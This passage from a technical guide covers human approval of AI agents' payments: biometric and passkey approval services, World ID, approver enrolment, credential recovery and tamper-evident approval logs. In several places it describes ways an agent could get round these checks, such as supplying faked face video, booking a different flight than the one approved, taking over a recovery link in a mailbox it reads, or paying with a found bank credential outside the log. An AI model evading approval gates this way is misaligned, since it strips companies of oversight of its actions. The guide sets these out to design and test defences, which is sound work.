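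In October, iProov launched a hosted service based on HAPS. It works with Cerbos, which decides whether a company's policy allows an action, and with agentgateway, open-source software that sits between agents and their tools. For the EUR 48,000 payment, the process would be:

1. Cerbos finds that the payment needs a person's approval, and the system holds it.
2. iProov's service shows the finance manager the exact action.
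3. If the manager approves, they complete a check of their face and its liveness.
4. iProov issues a signed credential that works once and only for this payment.
5. The system releases the payment if the credential matches it, and blocks the payment if the amount or destination has changed.

This design is sound if it works as iProov describes. It specifies the approver in advance, shows the payment outside the agent's own interface, and limits the approval to that payment. A company can check the last point with the tests for altered and reused approvals described earlier.

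iProov calls the resulting certificate "non-repudiable", which is too strong. Biometric Update's *iProov’s experimental HAPS protocol aims to close governance gaps for AI agents* describes HAPS more carefully, as binding a provider's assertion of presence and approval to an action. The signature shows that iProov reported an approval by the manager. If the manager denies it, the company has to defend iProov's match, including the camera, the threshold and the liveness result.

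An agent could pass a face check if it could supply convincing video of the manager's face. The results of injection tests therefore matter more than the argument from Bud, iProov's chief executive, that agents "will never have faces".

According to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, iProov is concerned about agents that can show a valid passkey authentication when nobody has verified the specific intent. That is a fair criticism of a passkey used only to log in, but not of one that signs the action digest. The face check adds protection if the manager has shared a PIN or lost a security key, so the two methods work well together.

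Trust Stamp, another biometrics company, sells a similar service to banks. According to Biometric Update's *Trust Stamp adds biometric consent checks for AI agent transactions*, the customer gets a prompt by text message, email or push notification, sees the transaction and takes a live selfie. The bank or the agent can start the request.

### Proof's x401

iProov's service suits a company that controls its own gate. Sometimes the business that receives the agent's request also wants to know who approved it. For example, a bank might want evidence that a real person at the company agreed to the EUR 48,000 payment. The identity company Proof designed its x401 protocol for cases like this.

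According to Biometric Update, the system offered by Proof has the receiving service request evidence before it accepts an agent's action. The agent shows the action to the user, who reviews it and authorises it with a biometric. A hardware-protected key then signs evidence linking the user's verified identity to the terms they approved, which the receiving service can check itself. The system is available through ChatGPT's app directory.

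x401 gives the recipient more than a login would because the signature covers both the identity and the terms. The weak point is the display, since the agent presents the action. As with any signed approval, the manager has to see the terms on a screen the agent can't change.

Foundation has built an x401 app for the Passport Prime, a separate device on which a person approves or refuses requests. The device displays the service making the request, the action, the expiry time and any mandate the agent holds. The app keeps approval of an identity request separate from approval of a payment, so that a person who agrees to one doesn't unknowingly agree to the other. Foundation has run the app on a simulator, so it is a demonstration rather than a finished product.

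A verified identity doesn't show the bank that the manager is allowed to approve the payment, so the company's own gate has to check the manager's current approval limit.

### How World ID establishes that someone is unique

The best-known proof-of-personhood system is World ID. It comes from World, formerly Worldcoin, a company co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman. World offers three levels of verification, and the business that asks for the proof chooses which one it requires, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services*. Worldcoin's *Add World ID to your app*, a guide for developers, explains what each establishes:

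| Level | What the person does | What the proof shows |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Takes a selfie with a liveness check | A human is probably at the camera |
| Medium | Scans the chip in a passport with a phone | The user holds a valid passport |
| High | Has their irises scanned by an Orb, World's spherical camera | The user is a unique person |

Only the highest level supports the full claim of uniqueness, since somebody may hold passports from two countries. To establish uniqueness, World has to compare each new person with everyone already enrolled. With about 18 million people enrolled, a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 would give each newcomer about 1,800 false matches. To keep the chance of wrongly turning someone away below 1%, the rate would have to be about 1 in 1.8 billion. The need for such a low rate is one reason to use irises, which differ more from person to person than faces do.

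Patel, the head of World ID at its developer, Tools for Humanity, describes the comparison in Biometric Update's *World ID, Dock deconstruct decentralized identity model for age of bots*. The Orb's scan becomes a code, which World splits into pieces and distributes among several computers. Together, the computers can check whether the code is new. If it is, the person receives a credential on their phone.

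When a company later asks for a proof, the steps in Worldcoin's guide are roughly as follows:

1. The company registers its application with World, receives a signing key and keeps it on its server.
2. The server signs a request that contains a name for the action, a nonce and an expiry time.
3. The company's page shows the request as a QR code, and the user opens it in World's phone app.
4. If the user agrees, the phone creates a zero-knowledge proof and returns it.
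5. The server sends the proof unchanged to World's verification service. It can't rely on the page to do this, because a page under someone else's control could simply report success.
6. The server stores a value from the proof, called a nullifier, and refuses any later proof for the same action with the same nullifier.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. For example, a person could prove that they are over 18 without giving their age. With World, the phone proves that it holds a secret belonging to someone on the list of verified people, without showing which person, according to earlier Worldcoin documentation.

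The nullifier lets a company detect when the same person repeats an action. World ID's *Crate world_id_primitives*, the documentation for part of its code, says that the system derives the nullifier from the user, the company and the action. If someone tries to claim a free sample twice under the same action name, the two nullifiers are identical and the company can refuse the second claim. Under a different action name, the same person gets a different nullifier, so the company can't tell from the nullifiers that both claims came from one person.

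World ID also has sessions, which let a company recognise a returning user. Session nullifiers don't guarantee uniqueness, so a developer can't use them as evidence that nobody has voted twice.

### Attaching an action to the proof

A gate could put the details of the EUR 48,000 payment in either of two places in a World ID request. The first is the action name, which can be any text. The second is the signal, an optional value that the phone includes in the proof. In Worldcoin's sample code, the signal is a user's account identifier.

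A gate could build the action name from the request identifier and the action digest, then recalculate it before paying, as it would with a passkey challenge. The manager would still need a proper approval page.

Nullifiers could help enforce a rule that two people must approve a large payment. If the gate uses the same action name for both approvals, one person answering twice would produce the same nullifier, even from two company accounts. Checking only that the usernames differ would miss this. But two strangers would also produce different nullifiers, so the gate still has to establish that both people are approvers.

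### AgentKit and the Vercel integration

World sells two quite different "verified human" tools for agents. AgentKit's delegation feature lets a person connect their World ID to an agent in advance, so the agent can show websites that it is linked to a unique human. The integration for Vercel's Workflow SDK, a toolkit for building long-running processes, pauses the workflow at the moment of action and asks a human for proof.

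#### Delegation in advance

According to Unchained, World launched AgentKit in March 2026 alongside x402, a payment standard that lets agents pay without a person approving each step. To set up delegation, a user connects their World ID through a web interface, generates a key and links it to an agent such as Claude Code. In one demonstration, agents searched for a shop that sold 500 "Human in the Loop" hats to verified people only, applied a discount and completed the orders.

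Delegation is useful for rationing scarce resources. The search company Exa gives agents with a verified human behind them 100 free requests a month, according to *World ID Expands Human Verification for AI Agents and Apps*. Without a limit per person, someone could run a thousand agents and collect a thousand free allowances.

The delegation is poor evidence of approval because it doesn't name a supplier, an account or an amount. This makes it much broader than the standing grants described earlier.

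World's product names make it easy to confuse delegation with approval. The company uses "AgentKit" for a group of features that includes both delegation and requests for approval. In October 2026 it announced World ID for Agents, which lets financial firms identify agents by proofs from the users who delegate tasks to them, according to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman’s biometric startup to help banks verify AI agents*. A bank that uses World ID for Agents should ask whether it will receive a new proof for each payment or only evidence of the original delegation.

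#### Asking at the moment of action

Worldcoin's *Human in the loop* documents the package for Vercel's toolkit, using a flight-booking agent as its example. When the agent calls an approval tool, the workflow pauses and the user's page shows a World ID request. The user completes it on their phone, and the page sends the proof to the workflow through a webhook. The workflow verifies the proof with World and returns it to the agent, which then books the flight.

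In a press release, World calls the result a provable record that a human was in the loop. As written, the example doesn't establish that the human approved the booking. The agent calls the approval tool only because it is instructed to, and nothing in the example prevents it from booking without asking. The agent also writes the summary that accompanies the request.

By default, the proof is also tied to the approval request rather than the booking. Its action name is the identifier of the call to the approval tool, and the booking is a separate call. The agent could therefore get approval for one flight and book another, and the proof would still be valid.

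A developer can fix this by moving the check from the agent to the payment or booking service, which should request the proof itself and hold the action until it receives it. The package lets the developer choose the action name, so the service can build it from the request identifier and the digest of the booking. To test this, the developer can remove the agent's instruction to ask for approval and see whether it can still book a flight.

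#### Okta's Human Principal

Okta, which sells identity services to companies, plans a product called Human Principal that would let a service check whether an agent is acting for a human and apply rules based on the result. World expects World ID to be one of the first verification methods Human Principal supports. The uses described so far, such as limiting requests per human, are closer to AgentKit's delegation than to approving a single action.

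In its April 2026 press release announcing the partnership, World said Okta was "planning to build" the product. Interested companies could join a waitlist for the beta. Biometric Update's *World targets central IDV, AI agent management role with selfie biometrics* also described the product as heading for a beta. The product doesn't appear to have launched since, so a company building an approval gate now shouldn't depend on it.

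### Why uniqueness doesn't give authority

World designed its proof to hide who someone is, but the finance department needs to know who is approving. An Orb-verified proof doesn't contain the person's name, so it can't show that they work for the company or that they may approve EUR 48,000.

UC Today's *What If You Weren't Actually There?* makes the same distinction for World's work with Docusign, an electronic signature company. World ID shows whether the signer was human, and a separate check must establish who signed. A summary of an online discussion by Dock Labs, an identity company, concludes that agents need "accountable delegation" more than proof of human. Someone has to be answerable for what the agent does, and an anonymous proof doesn't identify that person.

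The company could solve this by linking the finance manager's identity to a World ID at enrolment. The manager would present a World ID while someone checked their identity, and the gate would save a World ID session under the manager's name. Later proofs in that session would indicate that the same World ID holder had returned. But the company would then be using World ID as an ordinary login, which a passkey can provide without an iris scan.

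A proof is also only weak evidence of who is holding the phone. The Orb may have scanned the manager's irises two years ago. Unless the phone checks the user again before each proof, someone who borrows it unlocked might be able to answer the request. World's face check, which it uses for Zoom calls, compares a new selfie with an image from the original Orb visit. A company that relies on World ID for approvals should find out whether its requests trigger this check.

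Proof of personhood makes more sense where the service doesn't need to know who its users are. An online forum, for instance, could let each person approve an agent's proposed change only once, without collecting names, so that one user couldn't outvote everyone else with a thousand accounts.

### Regulators' decisions and World's replies

World's zero-knowledge proofs protect people when they use a World ID, but regulators have mostly been concerned with an earlier step, when World collects the iris scans. In 2025, Kenya's High Court ruled that World broke the country's data protection laws by collecting Kenyans' biometric data in 2023, according to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*. Spain ordered World to delete all the iris data it had collected in the country. Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise-scale authentication,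 but some aren’t buying it* also lists bans or enforcement in Germany, Brazil, Hong Kong, Portugal and South Korea.

World replies that it keeps very little that could identify anyone. Patel says nobody can turn the stored iris codes back into a picture of an eye. For passports and other documents with chips, The Block (2026) reports World's statement that no third party, including its foundation and Tools for Humanity, can read the data. Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations* says the latest version uses each nullifier only once, to prevent services from tracking a person by comparing records.

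These protections are better than keeping a central file of iris photographs, but they don't fully answer the objection. An iris code is sensitive even if it is never turned back into a picture, because it is designed to recognise the same eye again. Splitting the code among several computers helps only if their operators don't combine the pieces. Careful storage may also not satisfy a court that finds the collection itself unlawful.

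Moynahan, who runs the security company GetReal, disputes that World ID suits businesses. He objects that World built it to give consumers digital IDs in exchange for cryptocurrency, and that it relies on one kind of biometric checked at one point in time. GetReal sells protection against deepfakes, so he has an interest in the argument. World answers that users can now have several keys, replace a compromised one and recover a lost account. That deals with lost phones, but a new key doesn't change the iris that the account is based on.

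Many approvers would have trouble getting an Orb-verified ID. In April 2026, Axios put World's sign-ups at about 17.9 million, roughly 1.1 million of them in North America. World was adding Orbs in San Francisco, New York and Los Angeles so that most people there would be within 5 to 10 minutes of one. A finance manager in a country that has suspended the scans may have no lawful way to enrol there.

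An employer can reduce the distance by bringing in an Orb, as the investment firm VanEck has tried, but it then has to consider whether staff can really refuse the iris scan. Someone who would lose their approval powers, or perhaps their job, by refusing doesn't have a free choice. A company that wants to use a face check or World ID should therefore get legal advice for each country where its approvers work, and let anyone who refuses use a security key without penalty.

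## Enrolling approvers and replacing lost credentials

The gate checks a signature, code or face against something the company registered earlier, so an approval identifies a person only as reliably as enrolment linked the credential to that person. If a clerk registered their own security key under the finance manager's name, every payment the clerk approved would carry a valid signature in the manager's name, and none of the checks described so far would detect the substitution.

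*Confidentiality and integrity of the payment service users' personalised security credentials*, a chapter of the UK's version of the payment rules described earlier, requires payment providers to link credentials and devices only to the right customer, in a secure environment for which the provider is responsible. A company that runs an approval gate is in much the same position with its approvers.

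### Enrolling the finance manager

The company can enrol the finance manager in five steps:

1. Establish identity. A trained colleague meets the manager and compares them with an identity document and the company's employment records.
2. Confirm authority. Someone entitled to delegate the power, and not the manager, records what the manager may approve, up to what amount and until when.
3. Register the authenticator on a device and a page that the agent can't use.
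4. Register a spare authenticator and keep it somewhere else.
5. Test both with practice requests, including one above the manager's limit, which the gate should refuse.

Temoshok and colleagues call the first step identity proofing. Their middle level requires, for example, two strong pieces of identity evidence, or one of the best kind, whose digital signature the company must verify. An employer has probably seen an employee's documents already, so it mainly has to confirm that the person enrolling is that employee. On a video call, the guidelines require the company to run technical checks for faked video and to make unpredictable requests, such as asking the person to move an object in front of their face. Meeting in person is easier when there are only a few approvers.

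The first and third steps are best done in the same meeting. If the company instead emails the manager a link to register a key a week later, somebody else may open the link first. When registration happens outside a single protected session, the guidelines require the company to confirm the person's identity, either by a code they return or by a biometric comparison.

When the new authenticator is on a different device from the one where the manager is signed in, Temoshok and colleagues require a binding code. One device displays the code, and the manager types it into the other device or scans it as a QR code. The code works once, expires within ten minutes and must not be sent by email. An attacker might still trick the manager into entering the attacker's code, which would register the attacker's device. Displaying a QR code on the gate's signed-in page makes this less likely because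 the QR code normally also contains the site's address.

The manager should have to use the first authenticator to add the spare. Otherwise, someone who stole only the manager's password could add their own key. To add an authenticator, NIST generally requires a login at the strongest level the account supports or the level at which the new authenticator will be used, whichever is lower. The company must also notify the account holder through a separate channel.

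The tests need repeating because approvers change jobs and lose keys without telling anyone. AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026) describes test approvals that show an administrator which approvers are still active and reachable.

### What each method enrols

| Method | What the company registers | What still needs care |
|---|---|---|
| One-time code | A secret that the gate and the app share | Anyone who saw the QR code may have the secret |
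| Webhook or other callback | An account in a chat or sign-in service | Whoever administers that service may be able to take over the account |
| Passkey or security key | A public key, sometimes with attestation | Attestation describes the device, not the person holding it |
| Biometric check | A template of the approver's face | The company has to protect the template and eventually delete it |
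| Proof of personhood | A credential belonging to some unique human | The company still has to match it to a name and a role |

LibreFang displays the secret for one-time codes at enrolment and keeps it inactive until the approver enters a working code. This catches a failed scan before the approver depends on the secret, but it doesn't show who scanned the secret.

With callbacks, the company links the gate to existing accounts. AWS's multi-party approval service draws approvers from a connected identity source, and each approver accepts an invitation to join a team. The approvals are only as reliable as that source. If approvers receive codes by text message, the gate should handle a new phone number as carefully as a new security key, because NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* counts a changed number as a new authenticator.

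Attestation is optional for passkeys. Temoshok and colleagues advise public services not to turn people away for lack of it.

Temoshok and colleagues require the company to obtain and record the approver's explicit consent to biometrics. Their accuracy rules are stricter for identity proofing than for everyday authentication. When proofing identity, the system may wrongly reject at most 1% of genuine people, and its results for any demographic group may be at most 25% worse than overall. For example, if it wrongly rejects 0.6% of people overall, the limit for each group is 0.75%.

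### Losing a phone or a key

If the manager can't find their security key, the company should assume that someone else has it. Temoshok and colleagues require the company to suspend or remove the key promptly, and note that leaving a stolen authenticator active usually does more harm than disabling one by mistake. Reporting a loss should therefore be easier than approving a payment, and the guidelines require only one factor to report it, such as a password or the spare key.

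A company can suspend the missing key first and reactivate it if it turns up. The gate should also hold any payment approved with the key after the manager last had it, if the executor hasn't yet made the payment.

With a spare, the manager can carry on working and register a replacement in the ordinary way. Without one, the manager needs account recovery, for which NIST recognises four general methods:

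- a saved recovery code, which the person received earlier and keeps offline
- an issued code, which the company sends when needed and which expires after 10 minutes by text message or 24 hours by email
- a code sent to a trusted contact whom the person chose in advance
- a repeat of the identity proofing

Saved codes must contain at least 64 random bits. LibreFang's codes have ten letters and digits, which gives at most about 60 bits. An attacker still couldn't realistically guess one if the gate limits attempts. A bigger problem, described earlier, is that the codes can approve actions directly.

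### How recovery can become the easiest way in

An attacker who can't get past the manager's security key may try to have it replaced. If the company emails the manager a replacement link, anyone who controls the mailbox could use it to set up a new key and approve the EUR 48,000 payment. An agent that reads invoices in that mailbox could do the same.

Turnkey, which sells wallet software to developers, says that NIST requires recovery to be at least as strong as normal authentication. NIST's recovery rules are more lenient than that. At the middle assurance level, Temoshok and colleagues accept any of the following:

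- two recovery codes obtained by different methods
- one recovery code and one authenticator that still works
- repeated identity proofing

The same choices apply at the highest level unless the person originally went through the strictest identity proofing, in which case recovery requires a biometric comparison with the sample taken then. An approver whose hardware key meets the highest level could therefore recover access with a printed code and an emailed one. A company should have approvers of large payments repeat identity proofing instead, which takes little effort when they work in the same building.

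Turnkey's advice is stricter than the NIST rules in some ways. It recommends two independent factors, so an emailed code and a Google sign-in don't count as two if both belong to the same Google account. It also says the recovery session should only let the person register a new authenticator. Turnkey admits that this restriction mainly adds delay and a chance of detection, since the new authenticator then works like any other. It therefore also suggests blocking withdrawals for 24 to 72 hours after recovery.

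#### Resets by the help desk

A help-desk reset has the same weakness as the supplier's message about a new bank account, because in both cases someone can make a plausible request to replace details the company already holds. The remedy is similar. The help desk should call the manager back on the number in the personnel records, or have a colleague who knows the manager confirm the request in person. A second employee should also approve the reset. Turnkey describes a comparable arrangement that requires two people, controlled by different parties, to remove a lost factor.

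Administrators can also reset credentials without anyone calling to request it. AWS (2026) added a six-digit code to every vote in its multi-party approval service because identity administrators could otherwise reset an approver's credentials and vote in their place. The code goes to the approver's registered email address, works for ten minutes and allows three attempts. The code helps only if the administrator can't read that mailbox or change the address. NIST doesn't accept email for out-of-band authentication, so a payment gate should require something the administrator can't reset, such as a signature from the approver's own key.

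### Kite's recovery design

Kite's system lets people give AI agents spending budgets. *Kite Passport*, from Avalanche, the blockchain network that Kite builds on, describes a chain of authority from a person's credential through a wallet and an agent's "passport" to each transaction. Recovery matters a great deal because whoever replaces the credential at the top can control everything below it.

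Kite's *Passkey security overhaul* (2026) describes recovery for a user who has lost their passkey but still has their email account:

1. The user starts the recovery. Kite marks the account as "recovery pending", which blocks high-risk actions such as sending funds or approving an agent's session.
2. Kite emails the user a notice with a link for cancelling.
3. The account waits. The default delay is 72 hours on the live system and 10 minutes on test systems.
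4. If nobody cancels, the user can complete the recovery. Kite then revokes the old credentials and the user's other sessions in a single database transaction.

It makes sense for Kite to block payments before revoking the old passkey. If a thief has the old passkey, the block stops them from using it for payments during the wait. If the thief started the recovery instead, the real owner can cancel it and keep their passkey, because Kite hasn't revoked anything yet. Dfns' *Account recovery* describes a different approach, where using a recovery credential invalidates all the existing ones.

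Kite's *Release 2026-06-11* (2026) advertises a "one-click cancel link", but according to the more technical account, the link opens a page where the user has to confirm the cancellation. Without this step, a mail filter that opened the link could cancel the recovery and lock the user out for another three days.

The main weakness is that recovery relies on email. Kite mentions no second factor, and the warning goes to the same mailbox an intruder would need to recover the credential. The intruder could delete the warning, and a finance manager on a two-week holiday might not see it in time even if it were left there. Temoshok and colleagues require a notice by post if the only other notification address is the one that received the recovery code. A company could give faster warning by alerting the manager's phone, the deputy and the security team, and it could let any of these people freeze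 the recovery.

Delays of this length are common among wallet services. Gnosis also waits 72 hours, and Bron waits 48 hours and then requires codes from two "guardians" if the user has assigned them. The guardians address the weakness in Kite's design, where control of one mailbox is enough to complete a recovery. A company can do the same by having two colleagues confirm a recovery.

Kite also delays a user's first passkey registration and sends a warning if the device, browser and country are all new to the account. Without the delay, someone who had broken into the account could register a passkey before the account's owner did. A company that enrols its approvers in person doesn't have this problem.

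To test the process, the company can start a recovery for a practice account and check that the account can't approve anything during the wait. Opening the cancellation link without confirming the cancellation should leave the recovery pending. Once the recovery is complete, the old key and any browser session opened with it should no longer work.

### Departures, deputies and emergencies

When the finance manager leaves, the company should immediately remove their power to approve, even if their email account stays open for a handover. It should then revoke their authenticators and sessions, withdraw approvals that the executor hasn't used, and have the successor review any standing grants. Otherwise an agent could keep making payments under limits that nobody at the company remembers setting.

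A deputy needs their own enrolment, authenticator and approval limit, as well as start and end dates for their authority to approve. The deputy can approve urgent payments while the manager waits out a recovery delay, which makes a long delay much easier to accept.

If a payment needs two approvers, the company should enrol at least three. AWS's *Update an approval team* also recommends setting the threshold below the total number of approvers. If each approver is unavailable on one day in ten, independently of the others, a team of two can approve payments on 81% of days, and a team of three, any two of whom can approve, on about 97%. However, a third approver also gives attackers another person's credentials to target.

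Changes to the list of approvers should need approval too. According to AWS's *Administrator tasks for Multi-party approval*, an administrator can request a change to a team's members or threshold, but the team has to approve it. This stops administrators from quietly adding themselves, but it can also leave a team unable to approve changes if too many members have left. AWS's *Troubleshooting* covers that case and teams that stop working because someone deleted their identity source.

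The company has to arrange emergency access before it needs it. AWS, for example, lets a team named in advance authorise recovery of protected backups even if an attacker has compromised the main account. For a payment gate, two directors could each have a security key enrolled in their own name and kept in a separate safe. The gate would require both keys and alert everyone concerned whenever somebody used one. These keys should approve individual actions rather than turn off the gate, which would let through every other action in the queue. Stopping an agent should never have to wait for an approver.

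### Approvers who can't use a method

Some approvers can't use a particular device or biometric. A person with limited hand movement may struggle to touch a small security key, and a blind approver may not be able to line up a QR code or position their face for a camera. Others work where there is no phone signal, and NIST requires an alternative for people who can't receive codes by text or call.

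The alternative should protect the payment equally well. An approver who can't touch a separate key might use a device-bound passkey on a phone that they unlock by face or PIN. If enrolment uses a QR code, the page can also offer the secret as text, though the approver should use headphones if a screen reader will speak it aloud. The company should agree on the alternative with the approver at enrolment, because if an easier method were available to anyone when a payment arrived, an attacker could use it too.

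Identity proofing also needs alternatives for people who can't complete the normal process, for example because of a disability or missing documents. Temoshok and colleagues describe trusted referees, trained staff who can make risk-based decisions in these cases. The company has to record why it used a referee, what evidence the referee saw and what they decided. Someone who knows the applicant can also vouch for them, but must first prove their own identity to at least the same standard.

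The approval page should work with screen readers and large text, and the request should stay open long enough for someone who reads or types slowly. If an approver needs a colleague to read the page aloud, the colleague could leave out that the account is new. A page the approver can read without help helps show that they knew what they were approving.

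## Recording who approved what

An approval record is the stored evidence of who approved which action, when and by what method. An auditor might ask in March why the company paid Example Supplies EUR 48,000 the previous October. By then the finance manager may have forgotten the payment or left the company, and the approval screen may have changed, so the auditor has to rely on the record.

### What the record contains

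*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for controlling agents' actions as they run, requires a signed receipt for every action, including those the system refuses. Each receipt contains the action and its parameters, the agent, the person it works for, the policy that applied, the decision, the approver and the result. An approval gate should also record how the approver authenticated and what the screen displayed, which are not on AARM's list.

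In the running example, the manager refused to pay the new account and later approved a payment to the account on file. The record of that approval might look like this, with all times in UTC:

```
APPROVAL          REQ-8842
Action            pay_invoice, tool version 3
                  EUR 48,000.00 to Example Supplies
                  IE29 AIBK 9311 5212 3456 78
                  Invoice INV-2207
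Action digest     (64 digits)
Proposed by       Payments agent, run by the accounts clerk, 15:41:07
Policy            Version 12, "payments of EUR 1,000 or more"
Approver          Finance manager, staff number 2071
Authority         Payments up to EUR 100,000, checked at 15:46:31
Screen            Payment template, version 7, with the text it displayed
Opened            15:44:02
Decision          Approved, 7 October 2026, 15:46:31
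Method            Security key 2, with a PIN or biometric
Evidence          Signature, client data, authenticator data, nonce, public key
Previous entry    (64 digits)

RESULT            REQ-8842
Outcome           Bank accepted the payment, 15:46:33
Bank reference    (the bank's own number)
Digest as run     (the same 64 digits)
Previous entry    (64 digits)
```

The record needs the full action because nobody can work out the account number from the digest. It also needs the manager's limit at the time of approval, since the company may change that limit later. The record lists the method as "a PIN or biometric" because the gate can't determine which one the security key checked.

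The gate should save the text it displayed, because the template's version number isn't enough to reconstruct the screen. The screen also displayed facts from the company's records, such as the date of the last payment to this account, and those facts change.

The gate has to save the approval before the executor starts, so the result is a separate entry. An approval isn't evidence that the money went out. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) likewise separates evidence of who an agent is, what authority someone gave it, whether a particular request was allowed and what the system then did.

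#### Refusals and standing grants

The gate should record the refused payment to the thief's account just as fully, since the record may help the bank or the police. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), the receipt proposal mentioned earlier, has approvers sign refusals as well as approvals, so nobody can later deny having refused. That is useful, but a manager who has left their security key at home must still be able to stop a payment. The gate should accept any refusal from the manager at once and record whether they signed it.

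A payment that runs under a standing grant needs a different label, such as "allowed under grant 31", and a reference to the grant's own record. According to Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do*, the World Bank's Eichholtzer says every grant of authority should record the person or company the agent acts for, who gave the authority, who may use it, what it permits and within what limits, whether one person can act alone, whether the grant is still valid, and whether its holder can pass it on. She was discussing government services, where she says ways of checking whether a particular action falls within an agent's authority are still "to be built". A company can check this more easily because it writes both the grants and the software that checks them.

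### What each method leaves behind

The evidence line in the sample record has this much detail because the manager used a passkey. The other methods leave less evidence to check later.

| Method | What remains afterwards | Who could have produced it |
|---|---|---|
| One-time code | The gate's statement that a code matched | The manager's app, or the gate itself |
| Webhook | A service's statement that the manager approved | The service, or the gate if they share a secret |
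| Sign-in service (CIBA) | A signed statement that the manager authenticated | The identity provider |
| Passkey | A signature that depends on the action | Anyone who can use the enrolled authenticator |
| Biometric check | A report of a match, perhaps signed | The matching service |
| Proof of personhood | A proof and, in World ID's case, a nullifier | A verified person whose name may be unknown |

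Saving the one-time code doesn't prove to an outsider that the manager approved the action, because the company's server could have calculated the same code at any time. The code probably came from the manager's phone, but the outsider has to trust the company about that.

A webhook signed with a shared secret has the same weakness, because the gate could have generated the message itself. An independent log can make up for some of this. If the manager pressed a button in another company's chat service, that company's log may confirm the time and the account. The gate should save the service's message identifier so that the log entry can be found.

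A token from an identity provider is better because the gate couldn't have signed it. Providers replace their keys, so the company should save the provider's public key with the token. An auditor can then check the token years later.

A passkey signature is the strongest of these because the company never holds the private key. Schrock's format forbids shared secrets in any check an outsider performs, since whoever keeps the secret could rewrite the history. Only the enrolment record links the key to the finance manager, so the company has to keep that record for as long as it keeps the approvals.

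With a biometric check, the company usually has to defend the matching service's conclusion. A personhood proof may leave only a pseudonym, so an auditor can't tell whether the finance manager approved the payment.

### When the manager denies it

Security products often promise non-repudiation, but a signature rules out only one denial, namely that the company made up the approval without using the enrolled key. Suppose instead that the payment to the thief had gone through. The manager could accept that the signature is valid and still say any of the following:

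- Someone else registered that key in the manager's name.
- The manager had already lost the key.
- A colleague knew the PIN.
- The screen showed the old account number.

The enrolment record and the loss reports can settle the first two. Schrock pays particular attention to enrolment because a firm that runs the approval service can't forge the manager's signature, but can register its own key under the manager's name if it also controls the list of approvers. He therefore wants the manager's company to hold the key that signs the list. If the firm alone signs the list, outsiders should treat the approval records as the firm's own statement, even if the signatures look valid.

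The company can't use the signature to check the claim about the PIN, so it would need other evidence, such as where the manager was at 15:46.

The claim about the screen concerns what the manager understood, and Schrock calls a mismatch between the display and the signed action the gravest risk in his protocol. To reduce that risk, the approval software must draw the screen from the same data that it hashes. For valuable actions, the signature must also cover the template that produced the screen. Above a threshold set by the company, a second screen from an independent source must show the amount and the recipient. These measures make a false display harder to arrange and easier to investigate, but they can't show that anybody read the screen.

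The time between opening the request and approving it, two minutes and 29 seconds in the sample record, is weak evidence of attention. Someone who approves in two seconds can't have read the screen, but a two-minute delay may only mean that the person was answering the phone. Schrock suggests watching for approvals made in close to the minimum possible time, tracking how often people refuse, and running drills, with the approvers' consent, in which the display deliberately doesn't match the action. The drills are probably more informative than the timings because they test whether a particular person notices a wrong account number.

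### Separating the proposer from the approver

If the same person proposes and approves a payment, the record contains no independent judgement. Schrock forbids this and requires a different person for each approval when a policy asks for more than one.

With an agent, one person can formally satisfy the rule alone. Suppose the finance manager runs the payments agent and also approves its requests. The agent and the manager have different identifiers, so a check that only compares the proposer with the approver passes. That may be acceptable if the company mainly wants to catch the agent's mistakes, but it gives no protection against a dishonest manager who tells the agent what to propose.

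The gate can close this gap by also recording the person the agent works for, as *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* requires, and comparing that person with the approver. In the sample record, the accounts clerk ran the agent, so two people took part. A company can test the rule by having someone ask an agent to propose a payment and then try to approve it themselves.

Schrock acknowledges that two people can still collude and that one person may control two enrolled accounts. The record still names the approvers, which may deter some people.

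### A log that nobody can quietly rewrite

Signatures protect individual approvals, but a signed record can still disappear. A database administrator might delete the refusal of October 7, for example, or change the unsigned line that gives the bank's answer. A hash chain makes such changes visible. Each entry includes the hash of the one before it:

```
entry hash = SHA-256(previous entry's hash + this entry's contents)
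```

Changing a digit in one entry changes its hash, so it no longer matches the hash stored in the next entry. Deleting an entry from the middle of the chain causes the same kind of mismatch.

Someone who controls the whole log can still change a record undetected by recalculating every later hash, which takes a computer very little time. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that a log under the operator's control may reveal tampering but still requires outsiders to trust the operator. It proposes storing hashes of important records outside, on a blockchain. A company can instead send the latest hash to its auditor or to a timestamping service, which adds the time and signs the result. The recipient sees only the hash, so it learns nothing about the payment.

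An outside timestamp shows that the entries existed by a certain time. It doesn't show that they are true or cover entries written since the last timestamp. A company that sends a hash every hour could still rewrite up to an hour's entries, or roughly 50 if its agent proposes 400 actions in an eight-hour day. It could send a hash immediately after each large payment and leave the other entries for the hourly hash.

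The chain also can't reveal an action that was never recorded in it. If an agent found a copy of the bank credential and paid somebody directly, the log would show nothing wrong. The company should therefore compare the bank's statement with the log and investigate any payment that has no logged approval or grant.

To check one payment in a chain, an auditor may need every entry up to the next outside timestamp. Schrock uses a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs, then the results in pairs, until one hash covers the whole log. In his sample log of 90,210 entries, an auditor can confirm that a receipt belongs to the log with at most 17 other hashes, or 544 bytes, without seeing the other receipts. The log's operator might show different versions of the tree to different people, so Schrock recommends that outsiders compare the top hashes they have received.

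If the company cancels the manager's key an hour after the payment, the saved receipt still passes every check that an auditor can make offline. That is correct for a payment made before the cancellation, but it isn't evidence that the manager may approve payments today.

### Formats that outsiders could read

A company can keep good records in any format, but a common format matters when a bank, a shop or a court has to check an approval without access to the company's systems. Proof, the company behind x401, uses the term "Agent Evidentiary Gap" for the difference between what an agent can do and what it can prove someone authorised, according to Biometric Update's *Biometrics bridge human authorization and AI agent activity* (2026). Several proposals try to close this gap, and some are much further along than others.

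#### The IETF drafts

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, lets anyone submit a draft. Schrock, who works for a company called EMILIA Protocol, has submitted two relevant drafts.

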